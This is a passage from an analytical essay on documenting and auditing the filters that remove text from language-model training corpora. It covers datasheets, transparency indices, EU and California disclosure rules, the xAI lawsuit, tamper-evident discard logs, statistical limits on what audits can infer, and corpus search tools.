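Electronics manufacturers supply a datasheet with each component, listing its characteristics and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed the same practice for machine-learning datasets in *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018. They wrote dozens of questions for a dataset's creators to answer, including why they made it and who will maintain it.

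Several of the questions concern exclusion. Creators have to state whether the dataset contains "all possible instances" or a sample from a larger set and, if a sample, how they checked that it is representative. They describe any cleaning, such as "removal of instances". They also state whether they saved the "raw" data (Gebru and colleagues use the quotation marks too) and whether others can get the cleaning software.

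If a developer saved the unfiltered text and released the filter, an auditor would have nearly everything she needs to compare retention rates. The datasheet asks whether the developer did each of these things, but a developer can answer "no" to both and still complete it correctly. Its questions about groups, such as those defined by age or gender, concern the finished dataset, so a complete datasheet needn't show who wrote the discarded items.

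In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) designed a form specifically for language datasets. Under "curation rationale", creators state which texts they included and "what were the goals in selecting texts". They also specify the variety of language more precisely than "English", and describe the speakers' age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class. A reader can infer some omissions from these answers. If every speaker is a university-educated adult, the dataset has no children in it. The form suits a few hundred recorded interviews better than a web crawl, because nobody knows who wrote most of the pages in a crawl.

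In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed a standard document to accompany finished models. A model card mainly reports how well a model performs for different groups and combinations of groups. The paper accepts that developers may be unable to describe the training data in full, and suggests that they at least report how the groups are distributed in it. A card could therefore show that a model often misunderstands African American Language (AAL) without showing whether a filter had removed AAL from the training data.

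Many developers don't document their models. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a survey of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, which found that only 44.2 per cent of models had a model card, the standard form for documenting a model. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that later ones tend to follow standard templates but give little detail about data filters.

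### Tracing sources and licences

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, documents other people's datasets. For each one, they trace the original sources, the creators and their countries, the languages and the licence. Their first audit, in 2023, covered more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly for fine-tuning. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70 per cent of them, and the licences they showed were often wrong.

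*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) extends the audit to nearly 4,000 public datasets in 608 languages, from organisations in 67 countries. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but the auditors traced the contents to their sources and found that more than 80 per cent of the content in widely used datasets came with a ban on commercial use. Such restrictions can be hidden when one team collects material under strict terms and another repackages it under a looser licence. Provenance audits are best at finding this kind of problem because the evidence is in surviving documents.

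The audit also found that the number of languages and countries represented had grown, but that their relative representation had not significantly improved since 2013. For example, a collection could grow from 10 languages to 100 while the original 10 still made up 99 per cent of the text.

These findings are good evidence of imbalance among published datasets, but much weaker evidence about filters. A language may be scarce because nobody made a dataset of it, or because someone removed most of its text before publication. The country recorded is also that of the organisation that made the dataset, so a corpus of Swahili by Kenyan authors would count as Canadian if a Canadian university compiled it. In a study of web crawls, the group also measured how many sites refuse crawlers, but this doesn't show what developers discard from the text that crawlers do collect.

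### How disclosure scores have changed

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have graded AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In the 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, the average score fell to 40 from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed especially little about training data and computing power. The researchers had revised the indicators between editions, so part of the fall may be due to harder indicators.

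Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, applied 24 of the indicators to the pretraining of 41 models, or groups of models documented together. They classed 27 entries as open-weight, meaning the developer released the trained parameters but little else, and 14 as open-source, with code and data or enough information to rebuild them. Open-weight entries met 5.19 of the 24 indicators on average, and open-source entries met 16.07. Part of the difference comes from the definitions, because releasing code and data both qualifies a model as open-source and earns points.

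The table gives the number of entries that met some of the criteria.

| Criterion | Open-weight (27) | Open-source (14) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 23 | 14 |
| All processing methods | 10 | 14 |
| How the developer carried out each method | 6 | 14 |
| How the developer acquired the data | 5 | 14 |
| Five largest public sources | 1 | 8 |
| Share of each language | 2 | 0 |
| Share of each domain, such as news or shopping | 0 | 3 |
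| Enough detail to obtain the same data | 0 | 14 |

Almost every developer reports the size of its corpus. But the criterion covers only data "directly used in building the model" and excludes data the developer acquired but didn't use. Calculating a retention rate requires both amounts, so a developer could earn this point without revealing whether its filters removed 5 or 95 per cent of the candidate pool.

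The language criterion also has limited use for finding exclusions. It requires developers to report the share of each language that makes up at least 1 per cent of the data. AAL would be counted under English, and its 0.07 per cent share of C4 would be below the cut-off anyway. A developer could meet the criterion and still disclose nothing about dialects or small languages.

An entry can score zero on a criterion even when its training data is available. None of the 14 open-source entries met the language criterion, but all of them gave enough information for others to obtain the data, so a researcher with enough computing power could count the languages herself. A zero is more serious for an open-weight model, because outsiders don't have the training data and can't do that count.

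Islam and Zaman also made 24 comparisons between successive releases in the same family of models. Scores fell in 11 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. This is weak evidence of a general decline, because if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, 17 changes would split at least this unevenly about a third of the time. Some families show a clearer pattern. DeepSeek's score, for example, was 6 for its first three entries and then fell to 5, 4 and 3.

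Totals can conceal changes in what a developer discloses. Meta's Llama models show this best.

| | Llama 1 | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score, out of 24 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Acquisition, out of 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Processing, out of 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Account of sources | Seven named sources with shares | A new mix of public sources | Four broad categories with shares |

For Llama 1, Meta reported that 67 per cent of the training text came from Common Crawl, 15 per cent from C4 and the rest from five other named sources. For Llama 3.1, it reported 50 per cent general knowledge, 25 per cent mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent multilingual text. Meta again described how it processed the data, but it did not name the sources.

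Named sources matter because someone else has already filtered ready-made corpora. The Llama 1 report names C4, so readers can look it up and learn that Shutterstock's blocklist had presumably shaped about 15 per cent of the training mixture before Meta did any filtering of its own. The Llama 3.1 report describes Meta's own filters in more detail than the Llama 2 report did, but readers can't use it to check for earlier ones.

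The audit has some weaknesses. ChatGPT did the first round of coding, and although both researchers checked every decision, the second checked existing records instead of scoring independently. A falling score doesn't show that a developer withdrew a document, since developers also lose a point if they keep an old procedure without saying so. The sample includes only models whose parameters anyone can download, which excludes GPT-6, Claude and Gemini. The main public documents for those models are now the ones the law requires.

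### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Providers must follow a template that the European Commission released in July 2025. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) presents this template as a "common minimal baseline".

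The template runs to six pages. Providers identify the model and give the size of its training data, then describe public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, crawled pages, user data and synthetic data. They can report the amount of text in one of three bands, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold range. They are also supposed to list the top 10 per cent of the domain names they crawled. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that it was unclear whether this means 10 per cent overall or 10 per cent for each type of content.

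Providers don't have to disclose much about what they exclude. They report the size of their data after pre-processing, so the figure leaves out anything that quality and harm filters removed. Under the template's instructions, a provider that filters a ready-made dataset should not list the result as a new dataset. The final part of the template covers data processing, but it only requires providers to describe how they respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content. A provider therefore doesn't have to disclose a blocklist that removes legal pages about sex education, though it may mention the blocklist in an optional box.

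The gap follows from the law's purpose. The Act calls for summaries mainly to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, enforce their rights, and it wants them broad "instead of technically detailed". A novelist who suspects a company copied her books needs to know what went into the corpus. Someone whose writing a filter removed usually has no legal claim, and the template gives them little information about the removal.

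The duty applies immediately to models placed on the market since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office, which oversees these rules for the Commission, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now investigate providers, and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports maximum fines of 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. In 2026 the EU also amended the Act, changing some of its timelines and adding protections against intimate deepfakes, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the dates for general-purpose models did not change.

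The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists cybersecurity, safety and copyright among the subjects. A regulator can obtain details that a provider would not publish, but nothing in this list suggests that the Office is asking whose writing providers filter out.

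### What developers have published in Europe

Few developers complied before enforcement began. By January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Two of the three work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which reported 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), posted on 7 August. The Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later reached 80 summaries. The Lab could not find summaries for another 46 models for which it believes the law requires them. The threat of fines probably explains much of the increase, though developers also released many new models in those months.

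The Lab grades each summary for transparency (how clear, complete, consistent and accurate it is) and usefulness (how easily people can find, understand and act on it). The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
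| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The grades measure how well a provider answers the template's questions, so a high grade doesn't mean that the provider has disclosed what it left out. Of the 242 items that Blankvoort and colleagues score, only 17 concern data processing. Bria AI got full marks for that part, as did the Swiss AI Initiative for the first version of Apertus. The method also favours some kinds of developer. Bria, for example, trains only on licensed data, and the template requires relatively little information about such data.

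The table shows how much developers' disclosures about text can differ. It compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026).

| | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Named text datasets | Common Crawl | Six large ones, with a link to a full list |
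| Languages | "Strong English coverage", no shares | More than 1,000, no shares |
| Quality filters | Mentioned without details | Classifiers, which the institute makes available |
| Removal of illegal or toxic text | Keyword rules, file matching and classifiers, none named | A toxicity classifier, with a link to its training data |
| Amount removed | Not given | Not given |
| Groups affected | Not given | Not given |

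OpenAI says it "curated and filtered" the text for quality and safety. It identifies one excluded group, sites with a record of persistent copyright infringement, for which it consults a US government list of piracy markets. In the field for the most relevant domain names, it gives only categories, such as "legal and government resources". It also says it aims for broad geographic and linguistic coverage, but nobody could check this without knowing each region's or language's share of the text.

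The Apertus summary is much more useful to an auditor, because it leads to the datasets and the code. The institute had published the text-processing code for the first version and promised to do the same for version 1.5. But an auditor who reran the code would start from text that other people had already filtered, such as a version of DCLM's corpus selected for educational content. The institute writes that including so many languages improves the representation of many communities. That may well be true, but the summary gives no figures for what the toxicity and quality classifiers removed in each language.

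SpeakLeash, which develops the Polish model Bielik, mentions that its data include Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two small languages of Poland. This is helpful, but it again describes only what went in. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 is less helpful. Asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows the laws on personal information.

### California's law

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems released since January 2022 to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the law covers, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, their copyright status and when the developer collected them. Another of the topics is whether developers cleaned or processed the data, and why, which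 is closer to exclusion than anything in the European template.

OpenAI describes how it processes training data in one sentence of its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, writing that it uses "a variety of techniques" to process its datasets and improve its models' performance and accuracy. The sentence gives a purpose but doesn't identify any filters. The summary names no datasets and covers all of OpenAI's systems together.

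Such short statements are hard to interpret. In its California disclosure, OpenAI dates the start of its data collection to about 2018, but in its European summary it gives March 2013 as the start of the collection period for crawled data. The dates are compatible if the earlier one refers to archived pages that OpenAI obtained later, but the company doesn't explain the difference.

Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) also describes sources in broad terms, as publicly accessible, licensed and proprietary datasets. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) suggests that many developers had been waiting to see what OpenAI and Anthropic would publish, so more may follow this pattern. AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition. No court has decided how much detail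 a "high-level" summary must contain.

A pending lawsuit may settle whether the state can enforce the law. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The company argues that the law compels it to speak, is too vague, and takes its property without compensation by forcing it to reveal trade secrets. District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which American states can regulate more freely than other speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers must still comply. The appeal concerns only a temporary block, so the constitutional questions will remain open whichever side wins.

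### Trade secrets and cost

xAI's complaint, as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes it, calls datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company also argues that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect. This is a reasonable concern. A developer may have spent months finding a good source of medical text, and a competitor who reads its name in a summary could save that time.

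California replies that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the state's argument that the facts help consumers choose between models. The dispute limits how much the law can help auditors, because California can defend it more easily by stressing how general the summaries are, and general summaries reveal less.

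Several outsiders have supported the state. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a brief in which AI researchers and two advocacy groups argue that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its data, and that secrecy can conceal personal information, illegal material and leaked test questions. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, argues in its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that large companies control the information about how their systems work, and that transparency laws can break that monopoly. These are good arguments for disclosure, but they don't establish how detailed it should be.

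The trade-secret objection is stronger against naming sources than against reporting what filters removed. Suppose a developer reports that a filter kept 45 per cent of pages from one region and 30 per cent from another. A rival would learn almost nothing about where to find good data or how to build the filter. Exact thresholds and the examples used to train a classifier would be more valuable to competitors, but some companies publish even those. Li and colleagues at Meituan, for instance, gave their rules, their thresholds and the number of documents left after each step. This doesn't prove that every company could do the same without harming its business, since a developer trying to catch up may gain more from publicity than a leader would.

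Developers may also have a legal reason to disclose little, largely unrelated to competition. European summaries exist partly to help copyright holders enforce their rights, so naming a source may help someone sue the provider. That is a reason to expect vague lists of sources, but it doesn't apply to counts of discarded pages.

The other common objection is cost, and European law makes some allowance for it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models from before August 2025 may leave gaps if they can't find the information or finding it would be a disproportionate burden, but they must state and justify each gap. The burden should be smaller for new models, because developers can keep records as they work. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that well-funded laboratories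 should certainly be able to manage it. The best early summaries did come from small or public projects, but these mostly use public datasets, which are easier to list.

A basic record of discards would not take much storage. Olmo 3's pipeline started with 252.6 billion documents. If the log gave each document a 16-byte identifier and a one-byte code for the rule that removed it, the whole log would take up

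252.6 billion × 17 bytes ≈ 4.3 terabytes

which fits on one large hard drive. The log wouldn't contain the text, so an auditor would have to find the pages elsewhere.

Recording who wrote the discarded pages costs more, but a developer could do it for a sample. In the earlier example of a random million web pages, about 500 were in AAL, and native speakers could sort a detector's matches for about $4,000. If half of those 500 pages passed the filters, the margin of error on their retention rate would be about 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a gap like the one Dodge and colleagues found with the C4 blocklist, for a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model. The cost would grow with the number of groups, so someone would still have to choose which ones to measure.

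### Records of filtering decisions

Islam and Zaman recommend that developers state, with each new model, which parts of earlier documentation still apply and which have changed. This would take little effort and would prevent some of the confusion over Llama's sources. Blankvoort and colleagues want the European template to be more structured, since free-form answers are hard to compare. The Commission can revise the template, and adding fields for the amount of text before and after filtering would let readers calculate how much each developer discards.

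In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a much fuller record, a dated log of events and decisions from pretraining to everyday use. Small programs inside a developer's pipeline send entries to a store where they can't be changed later, and auditors search the store through a separate interface. Ojewale and colleagues have written open-source software to show that this is feasible.

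For pretraining, the log would record at least the source, collection method and licence of each part of the corpus, the policies for filtering and removing duplicates, and the resulting versions of the dataset. It would also record approvals, exceptions for particular sources, and the reasons for them. Model cards and datasheets usually describe a model or dataset as it was at release, whereas a log would also show when a filtering threshold changed and who approved the change.

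The recorded reasons could be especially valuable, because retention rates don't show why a developer chose a filter. An entry written at the time is better evidence of those reasons than a later paper, when the developer may want its choices to seem more deliberate than they were.

Ojewale and colleagues' minimum list would still leave out how a filter affects different groups. An invented example shows what a developer could add.

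| Field | Example entry | On the minimum list? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Remove pages with an English score below 0.5 | Yes |
| Approval and reason | Data lead: "reduces mixed-language pages" | Yes |
| Pages before and after | 1,000,000 and 880,000 | No |
| Per cent kept, by region of site | Northern Europe 93, Eastern Asia 81 | No |
| Alternative tested | Threshold of 0.3 | No |

A reader could identify the choice, the alternative, the uneven effect and the stated reason from all five fields, but from the first two alone she would learn only that somebody approved a language filter.

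The log also has to be hard to alter after a complaint. A common method is to give each entry a short code, or hash, that depends on the entry and on the previous code:

hₜ = H(eₜ, hₜ₋₁)

where eₜ is the new entry, hₜ₋₁ is the code of the one before, and H is a function that gives a completely different result if its input changes at all. Anyone who edits an old entry changes its code and every later one. If an outsider holds a copy of the latest code, the edit is easy to detect.

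This protects entries from later changes but doesn't make them true. An engineer could still enter a misleading reason or the wrong count. Developers would also control who reads the log, and Ojewale and colleagues envisage access only for internal reviewers and authorised outsiders. An independent auditor could test a few entries by rerunning a filter on the same pages and comparing the counts, if the developer had kept the pages or a public archive still held them.

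## What can an audit show once the discarded text is gone?

An auditor who has only the finished corpus can measure how much of it a group wrote, but not how much of the group's writing a filter removed. Bayes' rule connects the two quantities:

P(g | kept) = P(kept | g) × P(g) / P(kept)

P(g | kept) is the share of the kept pages that group g wrote, P(kept | g) is the group's retention rate, P(g) is the group's share of the candidate pool, and P(kept) is the share of all candidate pages that the filter kept. An auditor can measure only the first of these from the finished corpus.

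Suppose a pool has 1,000,000 pages, of which group A wrote 20,000. A filter keeps 10 per cent of A's pages and 20 per cent of the rest. The corpus then has 198,000 pages, and A wrote 2,000 of them, or 1.01 per cent. An even-handed filter would produce the same share from a pool in which A wrote about 1 per cent of the pages. Even if the developer reveals the size of the pool, many histories fit the result:

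| A's pages in the pool | Per cent of A's pages kept | Per cent of other pages kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 19.6 |
| 10,100 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| 20,000 | 10 | 20 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 24.5 |
| 804,000 | 0.25 | 100 |

Outside knowledge can narrow the range. If an auditor has good reason to think that A wrote between 1 and 3 per cent of the pool, then the filter kept between 6.7 and 20 per cent of A's pages, compared with about 20 per cent of everyone else's. A's retention rate was therefore somewhere between a third of everyone else's and about the same.

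With the pool in hand, the auditor can compare the odds that a page is A's before and after filtering:

[P(A | kept) / P(not A | kept)] ÷ [P(A) / P(not A)] = P(kept | A) / P(kept | not A)

In the example, the odds fall from 1:49 in the pool to 1:98 in the corpus. The odds ratio is 0.5, so A's pages survived half as often as other pages. An auditor who can tell which pages are A's can estimate this ratio from random samples of the pool and the corpus, without following individual pages.

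An auditor can also compare two corpora made from the same pool, because A's unknown share of the pool cancels out. If a second filter leaves odds of 1 to 70, the first was about 29 per cent harder on A, relative to everyone else, than the second. This comparison can't show which filter, if either, was fair.

Auditors can sometimes recover text that a developer discarded. Common Crawl keeps its old crawls, so an auditor who knows which ones a developer used can often download the pages again. Pages that a company collected with its own crawler are much harder to recover, since the originals may have changed or disappeared and the company may hold the only copy.

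### What each level of access allows

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | That the developer probably trained on certain documents | Whether it collected other documents and rejected them |
| Developer's documents | Stated sources, rules, totals and reasons | Whose text each rule removed |
| Final corpus | What it contains and each group's share | Each group's retention rate |
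| Filter code and candidate pool | Retention rates, if the auditor can label the pages | Manual exceptions, and losses before the pool |
| Discard records | Which rule removed which page, and any stated reason | Losses before the pool, and unstated motives |

In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) test whether a developer trained a model on a document by measuring how well the model predicts it. They split the document into chunks and compute several scores for each, including perplexity and the average log-probability of the least predictable tokens. They decide how to weight the scores using documents known to be in or out of the training data. They then compare the document's overall score with the scores of documents that the developer didn't use. In the usual calculation, if 4 of 99 such documents score at least as high,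 the p-value is (4 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 0.05.

This test could help a publisher who suspects that a company copied its books, but it is much less useful for finding exclusions. The test assumes that the developer did not use the document, and a weak score is consistent with that assumption but does not prove it. The auditor also needs similar documents that are known to be absent from the training data, so someone looking for a group's excluded pages would have to identify some of them before starting.

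Models also fail to reproduce some text they trained on. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) reports that the multilingual model BLOOM could not complete a quotation from *Macbeth*, although its training corpus, ROOTS, contained the passage in at least seven places. BLOOM did complete Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, which appeared in at least 47 sources in the corpus.

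Developers' documents seldom break down the removed text by the group that wrote it. *FLUX* lists the removals at every step for 10,000 files from one crawl. Language identification removed 156.4 million documents and 81 per cent of the tokens. A minimum word count removed another 9 million documents, which averaged about 52 tokens each. A reader can tell that the word minimum removed very short texts, but not whether teenagers or online shops wrote them.

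Totals do put an upper limit on a group's loss:

share of g's pages removed ≤ P(removed) / P(g)

If a filter removes 1 per cent of the pool, a group that wrote 10 per cent of the pool can lose at most a tenth of its pages, but a group that wrote 0.1 per cent could lose all of its pages. A low removal rate is therefore good evidence that the filter kept most of what large groups wrote, but almost no evidence about small groups.

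**The final corpus.** Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, had a language model look for systematic defects in the 26.5 million Slovak documents of FineWeb2, the multilingual successor to FineWeb. The model used a small set of tools to query and sample the corpus, and wrote each finding as a rule that selects the suspect documents. Three runs, costing less than $3 each, produced seven findings. A native speaker labelled samples without knowing where they came from, and the labels supported six of the findings. The largest was a machine-generated spam network of 1.4 million documents. Checking all the Slovak documents against the finished rules takes under a second.

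This takes few resources and can find bad text that the filters missed, but not good text that they removed, because the model was never given any of it. Šuppa and colleagues did not measure how much of each defect their rules catch, so they don't know how much bad text remains.

Their spam network also shows why a group's share of the documents is a poor substitute for its retention rate. The network makes up 5.3 per cent of the Slovak documents. If someone removed it, a group with 1 per cent of the documents would rise to 1.06 per cent, even though none of its own pages had been added or removed.

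Filters sometimes leave visible cutoffs in the text they keep. *What's In My Big Data?* reports that OSCAR, another web corpus, has no documents shorter than 100 characters because its developers filtered them out. None of the Slovak documents has a language score below 0.667, the threshold that FineWeb2's developers published. An auditor could work out such thresholds without documentation, but would not know how many pages fell below them or who wrote those pages.

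Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, released their code and a version of the dataset from after they removed duplicates but before they applied the quality rules. Hugging Face's *fineweb-2* page also has a data folder with "removed" in its name. An auditor can therefore compare the text before and after the quality rules were applied. The earlier version doesn't include pages the language classifier rejected, because that step came before it.

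FineWeb2's developers started from the documents that FineWeb's English filter had rejected, about 60 per cent of the text extracted from Common Crawl. If nobody had been able to retrieve those documents, the decision to make FineWeb an English corpus would have limited what FineWeb2's developers could build.

An auditor who has the filtering code but not the original pool of text can run the code on similar text, as Lucy and colleagues did with their ten filters. However, developers of leading commercial models often don't publish enough detail for anyone to reproduce a whole pipeline. The substitute text also needs the same preparation as the original. The pipeline for *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, cleans up extracted text before filtering it. In a test, adding this step raised the final number of documents by 19 per cent. An auditor who ran the same filters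 on uncleaned text would count losses that the real pipeline avoided.

**Discard records.** Rerunning a filter shows what the code does, which may differ from what happened in the original run. GPT-3's quality filter drew random numbers, so a second run would keep different pages, though it would keep roughly the same share of each group's pages. An engineer may also have exempted a favoured source by hand. A discard record made at the time would show which pages were removed and whether a source had been exempted. It would be even more useful if it listed every rule that a page failed, not only the first.

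### Why search finds presence more easily than absence

Several teams have built search tools for open corpora. *What's In My Big Data?* describes tools that count features such as document lengths and web domains, and that search the text using an index like the one at the back of a book. The tools covered more than 35 terabytes from ten corpora.

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, use a suffix array, which sorts every position in a corpus by the text that follows it. For the text "data are never raw", an alphabetical version of the order would be:

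- are never raw
- data are never raw
- never raw
- raw

This order puts every occurrence of a phrase in a large corpus side by side. The program finds the first and the last and subtracts their positions to get a count. Counting a phrase in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The index is several times larger than the text, but Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, reduced it to 44 per cent of the text's size and made 46 terabytes of text searchable.

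A single match proves that a phrase is in the corpus, but a search that finds nothing has several possible explanations. The tool may not cover the whole corpus. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train the Swiss model Apertus, so a page missing from the index might be in the rest. The spelling may also differ, so a search for "I don't" would miss the AAL respelling "iont".

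Approximate search can find text whose spelling or wording differs from the query. The ROOTS tool offers it alongside exact search, and *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) extends it to corpora of more than a trillion tokens. The auditor still has to think of something to search for. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues looked for offensive language with a word list that has 403 terms in English but only 14 in Filipino. If they had found little in Filipino, the short list would have been a likely explanation.

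Matches can also mislead. In 2022, after Elizabeth II died, the ROOTS corpus contained 231 references to the "death of Queen Elizabeth", but they concerned Elizabeth I, who died in 1603. An auditor who only counted the phrase would wrongly conclude that the corpus covered Elizabeth II's death.

A more basic difficulty is that people in a group don't all use a phrase that identifies them. To estimate how much of a corpus they wrote, an auditor usually has to read a random sample, and a sample can't prove absence either. If none of n randomly chosen pages is by a member of the group, the 95 per cent upper limit on the group's share is about

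3 / n

With 3,000 pages, that limit is 0.1 per cent. At that limit, the group could still have written about 365,000 documents in a corpus the size of C4.

Searching both a filtered corpus and unfiltered text comes closer to measuring what was lost. Suppose that, per billion words, a phrase typical of one community appears 40 times in the unfiltered text and 10 times after filtering, while an ordinary phrase on the same subject falls from 40 to 30. The filtering probably affected the community's pages more. Anyone can run such searches with Infini-gram mini, which includes the filtered DCLM corpus and three unfiltered crawls from early 2025. But DCLM came out in 2024, so it wasn't filtered from those crawls, and changes in the web between crawls could explain part of any difference.

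Other tools start from a model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that highlights passages in an answer that also occur word for word in the model's training data. It searches 3.2 billion documents in about four and a half seconds. The team warns that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the answer. The system also shows only matches, so if a model answers badly about a small town, a user can see which pages its wording resembles, but not the town's own website if a filter discarded it.

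### Losses that no processing record contains

Even a perfect discard record would cover only pages that the developer collected. It would leave out conversations that nobody wrote down and sites that the crawler never reached. It also might not show which group each listed page belonged to.

An auditor can use censuses, language surveys and recorded interviews to estimate how much speech never became text. A census may give the number of people who speak a language, but not how much they would have published given the time, the equipment or a standard spelling. Interviews record how some people talk when a researcher is listening. Censuses and interviews can help show that a large community has left little text, but they don't give a reliable figure for how much is missing.

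Pages that a crawler failed to fetch sometimes leave a trace. *What's In My Big Data?* found that many of the most frequently repeated documents in the corpora it examined were automatic messages from sites that had blocked the crawler. These messages show that the crawler was blocked, but not what the blocked pages contained.

An auditor can also compare two independent lists of a community's websites. If the first has n₁ sites, the second has n₂, and m are on both, a standard estimate of the total is

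N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose members of the community list 200 sites, an auditor finds 300 of the community's sites in Common Crawl, and 60 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 200 × 300 / 60 = 1,000 sites, so Common Crawl missed about 700. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a site more likely to be on the other. In practice, well-known sites are more likely to be on both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

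Community members may be the only source for sites that closed before anyone archived them. A former moderator can describe a forum and roughly when it was active. But she may remember lively threads better than dull ones, and she can't supply a retention rate. Her testimony is strongest on specific points that others can check, such as the forum's address.

Missing language labels are a different problem, because the text may have gone through the whole pipeline. Penedo and colleagues point out that if a classifier has no label for a language, pages in that language will be removed or filed under another one. The older classifier they considered has labels for 176 languages and the one they chose has about 1,880, but the world has more than 7,000. A discard record organised by language would therefore have no row for thousands of languages. Some of their pages would be counted under larger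 languages, slightly distorting those figures too.

Labels for authors are also incomplete. Lucy and colleagues could assign a country to 63.2 per cent of their websites by reading what the owners said about themselves. Using national web endings such as ".uk" alone, they could have labelled 10.4 per cent. Owners who don't mention a country may differ from those who do, so the retention rates for labelled sites may not apply to the rest.

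### Effect and motive

If the pool, the code and a complete discard record all survive, an auditor can show that a filter kept 10 per cent of A's pages and 20 per cent of everyone else's. This is evidence of the filter's effect, but not of whether the developer wanted that result, accepted it as a side effect or never knew about it.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes filtering with an unusually clear purpose. The researchers removed documents that discuss AI to find out whether such text affects how a model behaves. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and their filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data. They wrote that such a crude filter was probably unsuitable for ordinary commercial training. Suppose an audit found that it removed an unusually large share of writing by science-fiction fans. The researchers had accepted in advance that they would lose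 unrelated text, but they were not trying to exclude the fans.

Developers of general-purpose corpora often give higher benchmark scores as their reason for discarding text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that each main step in building the English corpus improved the results. Outsiders can check this reason by repeating the experiment. The reason becomes doubtful if the scores don't improve and credible if they do, though the developer could have had others.

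In a large automated pipeline, there may be no motive concerning a particular group at all. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues tested different thresholds for the language score in nine languages. For Swahili, the best results came from a threshold of about 0.3, which removed almost 65 per cent of the data. They then used the results to choose a formula for every language:

threshold = max(0.3, min(0.9, median − standard deviation))

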